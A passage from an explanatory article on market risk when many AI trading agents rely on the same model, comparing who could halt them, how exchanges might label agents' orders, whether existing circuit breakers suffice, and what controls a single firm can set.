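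The tiers would carry over more easily. If one group of agents sent a surge of orders, an exchange could cap their orders per minute, which would slow a cascade without stopping all their buying. The cap would need to exempt cancellations, or agents could be unable to withdraw bad orders.

Somebody would have to decide when to apply such a measure, and no one is well placed to do it alone.

| Who | What they can see | What they could stop | Main weakness |
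|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Its own clients' orders and holdings | Those clients' agents | It can't see the same pattern at other brokers |
| Model supplier | Requests from many firms at once | The model's replies | It can't see which orders filled |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | Orders from a member, or trading in a share | It may not know which orders come from AI agents |
| Regulator | Reports from the whole market, often after the event | Trading in a share or across the market | It is too slow for a crash that lasts minutes |

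Relying on the model supplier to stop the agents would be the most dangerous choice, even if the model is at fault. The supplier could switch off thousands of faulty agents at once, but they would stop without warning, leaving hedges half-finished and disabling any stop-losses that depended on the model. A supplier also has no control over copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

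It seems better for an exchange to act under rules the regulator has already approved, as market-wide circuit breakers do. Brokers could add an earlier safeguard. A broker as large as Robinhood has enough agentic accounts to notice thousands of agents selling the same share within a minute.

### Telling agents apart

A halt aimed at AI agents works only if the exchange can recognise their orders. EU trading venues already require members to flag orders generated by algorithms and to identify the algorithm. Adding the language model and its version to that record would be a modest change, and it would let an exchange see when orders from unconnected firms depend on the same model.

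Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable digital identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would make it much easier to find out who was responsible for an order. To reveal a correlated failure, the record would also have to include each agent's model, because the ten accounts in the example have ten different owners.

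Getting firms to identify their AI agents honestly is harder. If an exchange halted AI agents but let other programs keep trading, every firm would have a reason to call its agent something else. It would also be hard to define which systems count as AI agents. For example, a language model might choose the shares while an ordinary algorithm places every order, or a person might approve the model's suggestions in batches of 50.

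Even with perfect labels, an exchange would have to check whether agents were net buyers or net sellers in the few seconds before it halted them. Halting net sellers relieves the market, but halting net buyers removes demand, as firms' own pauses did in 2010. A halt for everyone avoids that choice because it stops buying and selling together.

### Why existing breakers may be enough

The best argument against a special halt for AI agents is that ordinary circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who is trading. They require no labels or definition of an AI agent, and a firm can't escape them by describing its software differently. They have also worked in real crises. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports that Hall stressed the task is to successfully apply to AI agents the rules that already bind human traders. Breeden, however,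 asks whether rules that apply regardless of technology will remain sufficient.

For US shares, the existing circuit breakers are probably an adequate last resort for now. No known market crash has resulted from agents sharing a model, and halting all AI agents would risk another flash crash like the one in 2010 for an uncertain benefit.

The argument is weaker in two places. First, price breakers don't fix the cause of the selling, so a shared fault could trigger one halt after another. Second, an exchange that knew which model was behind the selling could tell the supplier and the affected firms during the first 15 minutes. That is a good reason to start recording which models agents use now, before deciding whether to halt anyone.

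The other is crypto, which has no market-wide circuit breaker and never closes. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions within a day on 10 October 2025, after a US tariff announcement. Many of those closures were automatic sales that pushed prices down and triggered more sales, as in the ten-account example. Alpha Arena's first season began eight days later, with AI agents trading the same kind of contract.

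### What one firm can do

A firm can't see its competitors' limits, but it can avoid copying them by setting its own drawdown limit instead of accepting the vendor's default. It can also require a person's approval before the agent sells everything, and estimate the cost of an emergency sale as if ten similar accounts were selling too. For the $1 million holding in the small chipmaker, that would raise the estimated price move from 0.63% to 2%. Hedging carries a similar risk, because ten firms may all try to short the same fund.

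The firm also needs a rule for when the exchange halts trading. It should delete any waiting orders, as it should after a halt of its own, and keep the agent from opening new positions until the supervisor has looked at the reopening prices.

Stop-losses don't work while trading is halted. Suppose the account holds $1 million of shares with a stop-loss 3% below the current price. The market halts when the shares are down 2%, and they reopen down 8%. The stop-loss then triggers and sells at about that price, so the account loses about $80,000 instead of the planned $30,000. If the client can't accept that loss, the firm has to hold fewer shares before the halt, because no control on the agent makes it possible to sell during it.
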